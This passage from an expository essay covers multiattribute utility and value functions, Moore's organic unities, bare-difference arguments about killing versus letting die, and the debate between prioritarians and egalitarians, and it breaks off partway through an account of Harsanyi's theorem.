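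φ″(s + t)/φ′(s + t) = h″(s)/h′(s).

The right side does not depend on t, so the ratio φ″/φ′ must be constant. If the constant is zero, φ is a straight line and utility is a sum. Otherwise φ is an exponential function plus a constant, and exponentials turn sums into products.

The usual way to write the product is

1 + kU(x₁, …, xₙ) = [1 + kk₁U₁(x₁)] × … × [1 + kkₙUₙ(xₙ)].

Here U and each Uᵢ run from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best level and all the others at their worst. When every attribute is at its best, the equation becomes 1 + k = (1 + kk₁) × … × (1 + kkₙ), which determines k. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) states that k is positive if the kᵢ add up to less than 1, and between −1 and 0 if they add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, utility is additive.

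In the health and wealth example, dividing the utilities by 5 gives k₁ = 0.4 for health and k₂ = 0.2 for wealth, and k is 5. Then 1 + 5U is 3 × 2 = 6 for someone with both, 3 for health alone, 2 for wealth alone and 1 for neither, which gives back the original utilities.

With two attributes, multiplying out the brackets shows what k does:

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + kk₁k₂U₁U₂.

If k is positive, good levels add extra value when they occur together, so the person prefers an even chance of getting both or neither to an even chance of getting one or the other. If k is negative, each good level partly makes up for the lack of the other, so the person prefers to be sure of getting one of them. *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* treats this second preference as a distinct type of risk aversion that exists only with several attributes. Of the three forms,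 only the product with negative k represents this type of risk aversion.

Consider three tenants who care equally about a garden, a quiet street and a short commute, and about nothing else. All three rank flats by how many of these features they have, but their utilities differ:

| Features | k = −7/8 | Additive | k = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4/7 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| Two | 6/7 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
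| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a letting agency offers a gamble with an even chance of a flat with all three features or a flat with none. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ for each tenant. The first tenant would rather have a flat with one feature for certain. The second prefers the gamble to a flat with one feature, but would rather have a flat with two. The third prefers the gamble to a flat with two. Asking the tenants only about flats offered for certain could not have revealed these differences.

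Keeney reports that people can answer the necessary questions. For his doctoral dissertation, he interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The attributes were the percentage of requested blood that was not in stock and the percentage of stocked blood that went unused within its legal lifetime of 21 days. The nurse had no formal scientific training, but Keeney verified utility independence and built a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

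If each attribute is utility independent of the rest but their trade-offs are not independent, we can conclude only that utility is a sum of single-attribute terms and products of every combination of them, each with its own constant. Ten attributes can require 1,023 constants. Yntema and Klem used this form with twenty US Air Force pilots, who rated the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They compared each pilot's utility function with his choices between forty pairs of situations and judged the results satisfactory.

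### The general form

Even utility independence is a strong assumption. As Abbas notes, it implies that a person's attitude to medical risks never changes with their wealth, and that their attitude to financial risks never changes with their health. In *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, Abbas and Sun (2015) drop this assumption. They show that if a utility function satisfies mutual preferential independence and rises strictly with each attribute when all the others are at their best, it must be an "Archimedean combination" of one utility function for each attribute.

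We can derive the form from U = φ(v). Set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and its total value v to 0, with each subvalue also zero at the best level. Let wᵢ be the utility of an outcome in which attribute i has its actual level and all the others are at their best. Then wᵢ = φ(vᵢ), since the other subvalues are zero. If φ⁻¹ is the function that turns utilities back into values, it follows that

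φ⁻¹(U) = φ⁻¹(w₁) + … + φ⁻¹(wₙ).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

ψ(U) = ψ(w₁) × … × ψ(wₙ), where ψ(u) = e^(φ⁻¹(u)).

The analyst therefore needs n single-attribute utility functions and one more curve, the generating function ψ. If ψ is a straight line, we get the multiplicative form again. *Archimedean Utility Copulas with Polynomial Generating Functions* shows that polynomials of higher degree allow a wider range of preferences. For example, the person whose utility was the logarithm of two years' income fits the general form but neither the additive nor the multiplicative one.

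Mutual preferential independence thus leaves a whole curve undetermined. If one attribute is also utility independent, only a single number, k, remains undetermined, and additive independence sets k to zero.

### Measuring amounts of value

People often want a value function to show how much better one outcome is than another, even when there is no risk. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Sarin (1979) built a theory of such functions in which a person ranks changes as well as outcomes, judging, for example, that going from y to x is a bigger improvement than going from z to w. They call a value function "measurable" if larger differences in its numbers always correspond to larger improvements.

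Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a doctor choosing where to work, who rates San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If the scale is measurable, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Squaring the ratings would preserve her ranking of the cities but not all her comparisons of improvements. Like a utility function, a measurable value function is therefore unique except for its zero and unit.

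Strong separability guarantees an additive value function but not a measurable one. Dyer and Sarin add two conditions:

- **Difference consistency.** If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then going from z to x is at least as big an improvement as going from z to y.
- **Difference independence.** For at least one attribute, an improvement from one level to another is equally large whatever the levels of the other attributes.

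The first condition only links the two rankings. The second is more demanding, and it can fail even when strong separability holds. The person in the earlier example values a stretch of life by multiplying quality of health, the square root of its length in years, and a function of consumption. If this product also measures the size of improvements, and the consumption factor is 1, then raising quality from 0.5 to 1 adds 1 to the value of a four-year life and 2.5 to the value of a 25-year life. The logarithm of the product is an additive value function and ranks every pair of lives correctly, but it rises by ln 2, about 0.69, in both cases.

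Without these extra conditions, equal steps on an additive scale are equal only for trade-offs, and they may not seem equally large to the person. This is why the midpoint between qualities of 0.2 and 1 was about 0.447 for trade-offs but 0.6 for improvements.

Analysts often overlook the difference. In the Air Force study with 134 attributes, the project teams agreed on whether each attribute's curve was straight, bent or S-shaped before they assessed any points on it. Smith and Dyer object that these shapes are meaningless unless the scale is measurable, because an increasing transformation can straighten or bend a curve without changing any choice.

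A weaker version of difference independence allows the other attributes to change the size of improvements but not their order. Combined with strong separability, it makes a measurable value function either additive or multiplicative, for the same mathematical reason that utility independence does. *On the difference between the cardinalities of measurable value functions* (1997) points out that Dyer and Sarin's version of this theorem needs an additional technical condition.

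Some economists doubt that comparisons of improvements mean anything. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if asked to make one, he would ask what the question meant. No choice between outcomes reveals the answer, and people don't need it in order to choose. Dyer replies that people are quite willing to make such comparisons. This shows that they find the question natural, but it doesn't show that their answers all refer to the same quantity.

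Smith tried to give the comparisons a firmer basis in willingness to pay. If the doctor finds $100,000 in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, with equal prestige, then living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 a year to her. We can add such amounts to her salary to get an additive value function in dollars. But this assumes the amounts don't depend on her salary. If she would pay more to live in San Francisco when she earned more, equal sums of money would not represent equal amounts of value, and we would need some other way to compare amounts of value.

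Choices between gambles produce a utility scale with meaningful differences, but those differences may not measure strength of preference. A person who prefers a job they are sure to get over a gamble may do so because the better result adds little value, or because they dislike risk to value itself. Utility alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Fishburn and Wakker note that whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility measures strength of preference is disputed, and they take no side. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* treats value and utility as fundamentally different scales and finds that people's answers differ between them.

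The distinction also matters for claims about value. Someone who thinks that health does more good in a longer life can accept an additive ranking of lives while denying that health contributes a fixed amount of good. Moore's claim about organic unities also concerns amounts, so an additive ranking may not refute it.

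## Are organic unities failures of preferential independence?

Some organic unities are failures of preferential independence, but not all. If a ranking violates mutual preferential independence, some whole must differ in value from the sum of its parts, however we measure value. The converse is false, because a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts without affecting the ranking.

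Moore's principle, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), is that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, explains that Moore's first example was the consciousness of beauty. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that being conscious of a beautiful object has a great deal. He also thought that punishment could make things better by adding something bad. A wrongdoer's suffering and his earlier wickedness are both bad, but together they may form a whole that is less bad than the wickedness alone. These claims are about the value things have for their own sake, so they don't depend on whether punishment deters people.

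### When the ranking changes

Suppose that three things affect the value of an afternoon. Let a be 1 if a visitor spends it in quiet attention in a gallery, and 0 if she doesn't. Let b be 1 if a beautiful painting hangs there, and 0 if the wall is bare. Let c be the value of her lunch, from 0 to 2. The value of the afternoon is

v = a + b + 3ab + c.

Attention and the painting are worth 1 each on their own and 5 together. Now suppose the visitor has time for either the gallery or the best lunch, but not both:

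| | Gallery (a = 1, c = 0) | Lunch (a = 0, c = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare wall (b = 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Painting (b = 1) | 5 | 3 |

Lunch is better than the gallery if the wall is bare, but the gallery is better if the painting is there. So attention and lunch together are not preferentially independent of the painting. As with the car and the bicycle, no additive value function can fit this ranking. Whatever scale we choose, and whatever values we give to attention, the painting and lunch, the value of at least one afternoon will differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If the attributes are parts of the outcome, as they are here, a failure of preferential independence guarantees an organic unity.

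Nebel explains in *The Sum of Well-Being* that Moore kept a role for addition. Moore distinguished the value a thing has "as a whole", which arises from the combination of its parts, from the value it has "on the whole", which also includes the values of the parts. The term 3ab is the value as a whole, so seeing the painting has a value of 3 as a whole and 5 on the whole. But this formula puts no limit on how goods can combine, because the extra term can take any value. In an additive value function, no term depends on two attributes at once.

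### Unities that the ranking does not show

Without lunch, there are four possibilities: having neither good, attention alone, the painting alone, or both. Their values are 0, 1, 1 and 5. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would rank them the same way, so the ranking has an additive value function and satisfies independence. If seeing the painting really has a value of 5, Moore is right about this whole, but no ranking of the four outcomes could show that.

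We could detect the unity earlier because lunch was good enough to trade against attention. If the only lunch available adds ½, the gallery beats lunch whether or not the painting is there, and the sum a + b + c ranks all eight possible afternoons correctly.

Interactions in a formula are no proof of a failure either. If we multiply out (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c), we get

1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc,

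in which every good interacts with every other. But taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, as it did in Bergstrom's example with two goods. Suppose that each of the three goods is either absent (0) or present (1), and take logarithms to base 2 to keep the numbers simple:

| Goods present | Product | Product minus 1 | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 1 |
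| Two | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 8 | 7 | 3 |

In the third column, each good is worth 1 alone and all three together are worth 7, so the combination looks like an organic unity. In the last column, the three together are worth exactly 3. Both columns fit the same ranking, so someone who believes in the unity needs evidence that the third column measures amounts of value. The comparisons of improvements behind Dyer and Sarin's measurable value functions are one example of such evidence. Without it, anyone could produce an organic unity by squaring a scale on which values add up.

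This might suggest that rankings tell us almost nothing about Moore's principle. In fact, they can tell us a lot when there are at least three goods and each varies smoothly. Suppose the ranking is strongly separable, so that it has an additive value function V with subvalues vᵢ(xᵢ). Let W be the scale that measures amounts of value. Then W = φ(V) for some increasing function φ. Two goods interact if the level of one affects how much value the other adds. If the functions are smooth, the strength of the interaction between goods i and j is

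∂²W/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = φ″(V) vᵢ′(xᵢ) vⱼ′(xⱼ).

Suppose that strong separability holds, that more of any good is always better, and that all the slopes vᵢ′ are positive. If one pair of goods never interacts, then φ″ must be zero everywhere, so no other pair interacts either.

Such a ranking can therefore leave an organic unity undetected only if the unity is indiscriminate. An additive ranking is compatible, for example, with the view that any good adds more value to a life that already contains a lot of good, of whatever kind. Moore's examples are more selective, since the painting makes attention more valuable but does not change the value of lunch. When goods vary finely enough and at least one other good is not involved in the interaction, a selective unity always violates independence.

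### Joining parts and filling in a list

Moore's principle is about parts and wholes, whereas Debreu's theorem is about lists of attributes. Adding up the values of parts requires a structure like that of length. In Nebel's account, we start with a set of rods and an operation, written ○, that joins any two of them end to end. The result is another rod, which we can compare with the originals or join to further rods. The ranking of rods by length must be complete and transitive. It must not matter how we group the rods when we join several of them. Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison must never change the result, and no rod may be infinitely longer than another. If these conditions hold, we can give each rod a number u such that longer rods have higher numbers and

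u(a ○ b) = u(a) + u(b).

Only the unit is arbitrary, because zero must be the value of anything that makes no difference when we join it to something else.

An additive value function requires less, because we compare only complete flats. We never have to decide whether a commute on its own is better than a whole flat, and we never need two copies of the same level. The zero of each scale is arbitrary.

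The philosopher Erik Carlson, who has studied what organic unities mean for measurement, calls the condition about adding the same thing to both sides "monotonicity": a is better than b if and only if a ○ c is better than b ○ c. A scale that adds up the values of parts requires monotonicity, because adding u(c) to both u(a) and u(b) leaves the larger number larger. Carlson argues that most alleged organic unities are counterexamples to monotonicity, and that we could define organic unities as such counterexamples. This definition has an advantage over Moore's because it refers only to whether one thing is better than another and does not assume that values can be added.

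One of Heathwood's examples comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Suppose that contemplating a beautiful painting is slightly better than contemplating a beautiful piece of music. It may still be better to contemplate the painting and the music than two paintings that are exactly alike, because the first combination offers more variety. Heathwood notes that some critics resist such examples by saying variety matters only for its effects, such as preventing boredom.

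If Chisholm is right, the example violates monotonicity, but it need not violate preferential independence. If the attributes are the number of paintings and the number of pieces of music, an additive value function can fit the example, just as one fitted the preferences about trousers and jackets. But suppose we describe the afternoon by what the person does in the first hour and in the second. The painting is the better choice for the first hour if the second is empty, but the music is better if the second is spent on a similar painting. Preferential independence fails for these attributes, although the value of variety has not changed.

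Preferential independence fails if we list who committed a crime and who is punished for it as separate attributes, though this is a very natural list. Carlson discusses a case from Sven Danielsson in which Alf and Beth could each commit the same crime, and the two crimes would be equally bad. If Beth will be punished, it is better that she committed the crime than that Alf did. If Alf will be punished, it is better that he did. Even people who see nothing good in retribution can agree that punishing the innocent is worse than punishing the guilty. The ranking of who committed the crime therefore depends on who is punished, so no sum with one term for each attribute can represent the value of the whole.

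Carlson has also argued that Moore's principle is compatible with additive measurement, although most philosophers assume that it isn't. This is consistent with what he says about monotonicity, because additive measurement requires only that one way of combining things behaves like addition, and other ways may not. For example, two 10-ohm resistors have a combined resistance of 20 ohms when connected in series, but 5 ohms when connected in parallel. Resistance is still additively measurable, because connecting resistors in series obeys the conditions.

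Value could work in a similar way. The values of a crime and its deserved punishment may not add when the two are combined, but the value of that combination may still add to the value of an unrelated concert in another city. We could then use unrelated combinations to build a scale, measure the crime, the punishment and the two together, and check whether the third number is the sum of the first two. Moore seems to need a scale of this kind, because the claim that a whole's value differs from the sum of its parts' values would be meaningless if sums of value were meaningless.

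Carlson finds it harder to combine additivity with another claim, that some goods may be so important that no number of lesser goods could outweigh them. For example, someone might think that no number of pleasant lunches could be worth as much as a friendship. This view conflicts with the Archimedean condition. Carlson argues that organic unities cannot reasonably explain this view, and that anyone who accepts both it and additivity must give up some traditional claims about intrinsic value.

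### Can a part change its value?

Moore needed organic unities because he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* explains. On this view, pleasure is equally good wherever it occurs, even when its object is someone else's pain. Since pleasure in another's pain seems bad, Moore had to attribute the badness to the whole. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's simpler view is that this pleasure is not good in the first place.

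*Two kinds of holism about values* presents the disagreement between Moore and Dancy as a choice between two assumptions. One is that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and the other is that a part keeps the same value in every whole. Together they imply an atomism that the paper considers absurd. Moore rejects the first assumption and Dancy rejects the second. The paper sides with Moore, partly because Dancy's view multiplies values unnecessarily. Dancy's view also doesn't settle whether, when John enjoys Mary's pain, his pleasure is bad because of her pain or her pain is worse because of his pleasure. Moore doesn't have to choose, since he attributes the badness to the combination.

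Carlson doubts that Dancy's approach can rescue addition by treating the value of a whole as the sum of the values that its parts have within it. In the case of Alf and Beth, monotonicity requires that if Beth's crime with Beth's punishment is better than Alf's crime with Beth's punishment, then Beth's crime is better than Alf's. We would then have to say that punishing Beth makes her crime less bad than Alf's identical crime. It is more plausible that the crimes remain equally bad and that the punishment is less bad when it falls on the person who deserves it, but that violates monotonicity.

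Even if nobody is punished, it seems true that punishing Beth for her own crime would be better than punishing her for Alf's. Yet the two crimes are equally bad in that situation, so monotonicity requires the two combinations to be equally bad too. A defender could reply that only things that actually happen have value. But then we could not say that Cecil's being happy at noon is better than his being unhappy at noon, because the two can't both happen. The reply also leaves very few combinations to measure. Suppose there are three items, a, b and c, the only combination is b ○ c, and the ranking from best to worst is b ○ c, a, b, c. Many scales fit this ranking, and on most of them the value of b ○ c is not the sum of the values of b and c.

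None of this affects preferential independence, which concerns only the ranking of complete outcomes. Moore can give John's malicious pleasure a value of +5 and the combination an extra −15. Dancy can give the pleasure itself a value of −10. They disagree about whether the pleasure itself is bad, but they can rank every possible world the same way.

### Does anyone need organic unities?

Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, argues that the standard examples do not show that such unities exist. His main case, the source of the numbers just given, is John's pleasure at Mary's pain. If this state has a value of −10 and its only valuable part, John's being pleased, has a value of +5, it is an organic unity. We can't count Mary's pain as the bad part, because she may not be in pain. John's pleasure is malicious even if he only believes that she is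 suffering.

Zimmerman denies that John's being pleased has a value of +5. He argues that if we leave open what John is pleased about, the state is neither good, bad nor neutral, because the description is too thin to evaluate. He calls such states "evaluatively inadequate". His argument assumes that if something is good, it is fitting to welcome it for its own sake, and he sees nothing to welcome when someone enjoys another person's pain. He finds it odd to say that this state contains something good whose goodness the rest of the state has turned into evil.

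He points out that even a simple hedonist can use the idea. If the value of a pleasure is its duration multiplied by its intensity, a pleasure of duration 10 and intensity 5 has a value of 50, but a pleasure of no stated duration or intensity has no particular value.

Zimmerman also has to avoid counting the same value repeatedly. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting down and smoking a cigar. This state is presumably as bad as being pleased at her pain, so its value is −10. But two of its parts, being pleased at her pain and being pleased at her pain while sitting down, also have a value of −10 each, and adding them gives −20. Zimmerman therefore adds up only basic values, where a state has basic value if it has value and none of its parts do. Being pleased at Mary's pain has basic value, and the more detailed states get their value from it.

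Noah Lemos objects that it is fitting to prefer someone's being pleased to someone's being in pain, even if we know no more about either state. If so, both states must have value after all. Zimmerman replies that such a state can occur only as part of some more specific state, and that we prefer being pleased for the sake of the more specific states. This seems right, at least about pleasure. A person who hears only that John is pleased may be glad, but probably because most pleasures are innocent.

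Even so, the ranking of whole states still violates preferential independence. Suppose John receives news about Mary and is either pleased or unmoved. It is better that he is pleased if the news is that she has recovered, but unmoved if the news is that she is in pain. John's reaction is therefore not preferentially independent of the news, so we can't score outcomes by adding a number for the reaction to a number for the news. Zimmerman doesn't dispute rankings of this kind, and remarks that people on both sides of the debate usually evaluate the wholes in the same way. He keeps value additive by reducing the sum to a single term, the value of being pleased at this particular news. Brown (2020) observes in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that additivity becomes trivially true if the only part of a whole that has value is the whole itself.

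Chisholm called the effect of such wholes on their parts "defeat", and Zimmerman distinguishes three degrees of it. Each has a different effect on independence:

- **Inversion.** The whole turns something good into something bad, as in John's case. The ranking of reactions reverses when the news changes, so even weak separability fails.
- **Nullification.** The pleasure adds nothing when its object is Mary's pain. The preference for being pleased turns into indifference, which violates strict independence but not the non-strict version that George studied.
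- **Mitigation.** The pleasure still makes things better, but by less. The ranking of reactions stays the same, and the loss shows only if there is some other good to trade against the pleasure, as lunch was for the visitor to the gallery.

Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman. Suppose that Jane is pained at Mary's pain, and that this is good because it is compassionate. Zimmerman rejects this assumption but accepts it for the sake of argument. He also grants that Jane's pain, which has a definite duration and intensity, is bad. Since he can't say that her pain has no value, he looks for a good part of the whole to balance it, and suggests that this could be Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion. He admits that he has no argument that this part would have the right amount of value, but he sees no good reason to deny it.

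The best reply comes from W. D. Ross, whom Zimmerman quotes. Ross thought that a whole may owe some of its value to the relations between its elements, and that we can't fairly count those relations as another element just to save the sum. Zimmerman answers that although a relation can't be part of an object, an instance of a relation might be part of a state. Even if it can, an emotion is appropriate only if it suits its object, so we can't tell whether this part is present without considering the emotion and its object together. In the formula for the afternoon in the gallery, this part would correspond to the term 3ab, which depends on both the attention and the painting, so the formula still isn't a sum of one term for each.

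Zimmerman concludes only that Moore had no right to call the existence of organic unities "certain", not that there are none. He also doubts that much depends on the question, except for the problem of evil. Heathwood explains that if bad things can be essential parts of better wholes, a good and all-powerful God might have a reason to allow them. But the ranking of the wholes matters a great deal to anyone who wants to score outcomes attribute by attribute, and Zimmerman's argument doesn't change that ranking.

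### What contrast arguments assume

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. The best-known example is James Rachels's (1975) test of whether killing is worse than letting die, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. The cases are otherwise the same. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, other factors must explain the difference.

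Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to this form of argument. Rachels moves from one pair of cases to all of them, so he must assume that if a factor matters, it makes a difference in every pair in which the other factors are equal. Kagan thinks this presupposes that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of its factors. He argues that someone could describe another pair, just as carefully matched, in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. If one pair is enough to settle the matter, the two pairs prove a contradiction. Kagan also asks why we should expect the factors to combine by addition instead of, say, multiplication.

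Rachels needs a weaker assumption than additivity, though. Suppose that the badness of an act is the product of two numbers. One is 2 for killing and 1 for letting die, and the other depends on the circumstances. If the second number is always positive, killing is worse in every matched pair, and a single pair is enough to discover this. Rachels needs only that whether an act is killing or letting die is preferentially independent of the other factors, so that if the two are equally bad in one set of circumstances, they are equally bad in all.

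The argument fails if the number for the circumstances can be zero. When there is no other way to survive a murderous attacker, killing him and letting him die might be equally blameless. It could still be worse to kill an innocent person than to let one die. A pair of cases about attackers would then show no difference, even though the distinction between killing and letting die matters in other cases.

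It also fails if badness has a ceiling. Suppose that killing usually makes an act worse by 2 points, that no act can score more than 10 for badness, and that planning to drown a child already scores 10. Smith's and Jones's acts are then equally bad, but killing would be worse than letting die if their motives were less terrible. In this example, killing is always either worse than letting die or equally bad, so the ranking is separable in the non-strict sense. With such a ranking, a single pair of cases in which killing is worse shows that killing matters and never improves an act, but a pair in which the two are equally bad shows nothing about other circumstances. Rachels's argument relies on an equally bad pair, so it is more vulnerable than an argument for the opposite conclusion would be.

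Larger conclusions require stronger assumptions. Someone who uses one pair to measure how much worse killing is, then applies the result to other cases, must assume that the difference is the same size in all circumstances. Dyer and Sarin called this condition difference independence. Testing several factors separately and then weighing them against one another in a complicated case, such as killing one person to save five, requires something close to the full additive assumption that Kagan attacked.

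Philosophers still argue over pairs of cases. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill defends a pair in which killing seems worse than letting die, against Rachels and a more recent defender, Kopeikin. Hill writes that at least one side's intuition must be mistaken, so each side must explain why the other's cases mislead people. That is true if the intuitions are about killing and letting die in general. But both can be correct if each is only about its own pair and the importance of killing depends on the circumstances. Anyone who gives this answer should say which circumstances matter and why, since otherwise they could dismiss any inconvenient pair in the same way.

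## Should the value of one person's wellbeing depend on how others fare?

If each person's wellbeing is an attribute, as in Broome's *Weighing Goods*, an outcome for Ann, Bob and Cat is a list such as (3, 3, 1). The numbers are levels of wellbeing that we can compare between people, and outcomes are ranked by how good they are overall. Strong separability then means that if a person is as well off in one outcome as in another, their level of wellbeing doesn't affect which outcome is better.

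Broome's principle of personal good is a weaker condition. If one option is better than another for someone and at least as good for everyone, it is better. If two options are equally good for each person, they are equally good. For outcomes without risk, this guarantees only weak separability, meaning that more wellbeing for Ann is an improvement if Bob's and Cat's wellbeing stays fixed. If Ann gains and Bob loses, the principle doesn't determine which outcome is better, or whether the answer may depend on Cat's wellbeing.

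### Priority and equality

Broome adds two conditions. Impartiality means that swapping people's levels of wellbeing makes no difference, so (3, 1, 2) is as good as (1, 3, 2). The Pigou–Dalton condition, which economists use to express the value of equality, is that moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the two don't change places. For example, (3, 3, 1) must be better than (2, 4, 1).

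If the ordering is also continuous and strongly separable, Debreu's theorem gives it an additive value function, v₁(w₁) + v₂(w₂) + v₃(w₃). By impartiality, v₁(a) + v₂(b) = v₁(b) + v₂(a) for any two levels a and b, so v₁ and v₂ differ only by a constant. The same is true of v₃, so we can use one function f for everyone:

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + f(w₃).

The Pigou–Dalton condition requires that 2f(3) > f(2) + f(4), so raising a person's wellbeing from 2 to 3 must add more value than raising it from 3 to 4. Because the condition applies at every level, f must be strictly concave, meaning each further unit of wellbeing adds less value than the one before.

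This view is prioritarianism. A benefit counts for more the lower the recipient's own level of wellbeing, regardless of how others fare. The philosopher Derek Parfit named it "the priority view" in a 1991 lecture, though Broome notes that it was already close to the standard account of equality in economics. Utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing itself, is also strongly separable, but it violates the Pigou–Dalton condition because a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

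Parfit called people who value equality but reject strong separability egalitarians. Broome's example of such a view multiplies people's levels in pairs and adds up the products. For Ann, Bob and Cat at positive levels a, b and c, the value is

ab + ac + bc = ab + c(a + b).

A transfer between Ann and Bob leaves a + b unchanged and raises ab if it brings them closer together, so the Pigou–Dalton condition holds. But Cat's level can change how we should rank two distributions between Ann and Bob:

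| | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat at 1 | 15 | 13 |
| Cat at 5 | 39 | 41 |

The equal distribution is better when Cat is badly off, but the one with the larger total is better when she is well off. A prioritarian could prefer either distribution, but would have to prefer the same one in both rows. With only Ann and Bob, the formula would be ab, which ranks distributions the same way as the prioritarian sum log a + log b. So when no risk is involved, we need at least three people to tell this egalitarian view from a prioritarian one.

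Some prioritarian orderings have no value function. The leximin ordering compares the worst-off people in two distributions first, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are tied, and so on. It ranks (2, 2) above (1, 9). If we add Cat at 0 to both, the worst-off people tie, the next comparison is 2 against 1, and the ranking stays the same. Leximin is strongly separable and satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition, but like other orderings with absolute priorities, it is not continuous and no assignment of numbers can represent it. Broome defines prioritarianism by the ordering rather than by a formula so that the definition includes leximin, which Parfit thought was John Rawls's real view of equality.

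The simpler maximin rule has a value function, which is the level of the worst-off person. It ranks (2, 2) above (1, 9), but adding Cat at 0 to both makes them equally good. It also gives no weight to transfers between people above the lowest level.

### Levelling down

Parfit's main argument against egalitarianism was the levelling-down objection. Suppose Ann's wellbeing is 4 and Bob's is 1, and Ann's falls to 1. Parfit claimed that egalitarians must think this is better in one respect, because there is less inequality, although nobody has gained. He thought prioritarians can say that it is better in no respect.

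Broome replies that the formulas don't support this contrast. Levelling down raises none of the terms in the sum of pairwise products. A prioritarian formula also implies that inequality is bad. Broome follows the economist Marc Fleurbaey in measuring its badness as total wellbeing minus the value of the distribution. If f is the square root, (4, 1) has a total of 5 and a value of 3, so the badness is 2. After levelling down to (1, 1), the total and the value are both 2, so the badness is 0.

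This measure is too crude, because it gives (4, 4) a badness of 4 although there is no inequality. A better measure uses the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Economists call this level the equally distributed equivalent. For (4, 1) it is 2.25, since √2.25 + √2.25 = 3. Average wellbeing is 2.5, so the loss from inequality is 0.25 per person. Levelling down removes that loss, so Broome's point still holds.

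A prioritarian could still say that the reason for the ranking is how badly off each person is, and that the loss from inequality is just a by-product. But that is a claim about reasons, and people can accept the same ranking for different reasons. The levelling-down objection doesn't show that the ranking must be strongly separable.

### Two gambles

In an exchange with Broome in 2015, Fleurbaey questioned whether the distinction between egalitarians and prioritarians matters much. Someone can value equality and accept separability at once, so people on the two sides may have the same ranking. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, agrees that both views value equality, but says that only prioritarianism has an additive value function. He also describes two options on which, he argues, they must disagree. Each depends on the toss of a fair coin:

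| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option G | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Option H | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 2 or 1 under both options. They are certain to end up equal under G and unequal under H. A prioritarian who takes the expected value of the sum gets f(2) + f(1) for both options and is indifferent. An egalitarian prefers G. For example, an egalitarian could rank the options by the expected product of the two levels, which is 2.5 for G and 2 for H.

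But two people can rank all certain outcomes the same way and still disagree about G and H. The product ab and the sum log a + log b give the same ranking of distributions between Ann and Bob, yet the expected product is higher for G than for H, while the expected sum of logarithms is not. An additive ranking of certain outcomes does not determine attitudes to risk, as with the tenants who all ranked flats by the number of features.

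Prioritarians can use this freedom. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (Adler 2025) discusses a version of prioritarianism that ranks options by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. If f is the square root, this expected value is 1.5 for G and about 1.46 for H, so G is better. Fleurbaey is therefore right that accepting separability for sure outcomes doesn't commit anyone to indifference between G and H. Broome's contrast holds only if prioritarians also take the expectation of the sum itself.

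### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Marcus Fleming, who proved a version of Debreu's result for wellbeing in 1952, defended strong separability across people by arguing that it lets us ignore parts of the world that we cannot affect. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, add that it extends the individualism behind the principle of personal good. If only Ann and Bob are affected, the principle makes the ranking depend on them alone when their interests agree, and separability does the same when their interests conflict. If Cat would feel envy or suffer from lower status, she is affected too, and her wellbeing already includes the harm.

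An egalitarian can reply that how Ann and Bob compare with Cat is part of what matters, even if Cat feels nothing. Appealing to individualism then seems to assume what is in dispute. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi offered an argument that doesn't start from separability across people. In Broome's version, it has three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
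- The overall ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
- The principle of personal good holds for prospects.

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking then has a utility function that is a sum of utility functions, one for each person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann also likes apples, and Bob strawberries. On each person's own scale, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Let M be the overall utility, with M = 1 if both get bananas and M = 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two gambles:

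- an even chance that Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or that both get coconuts
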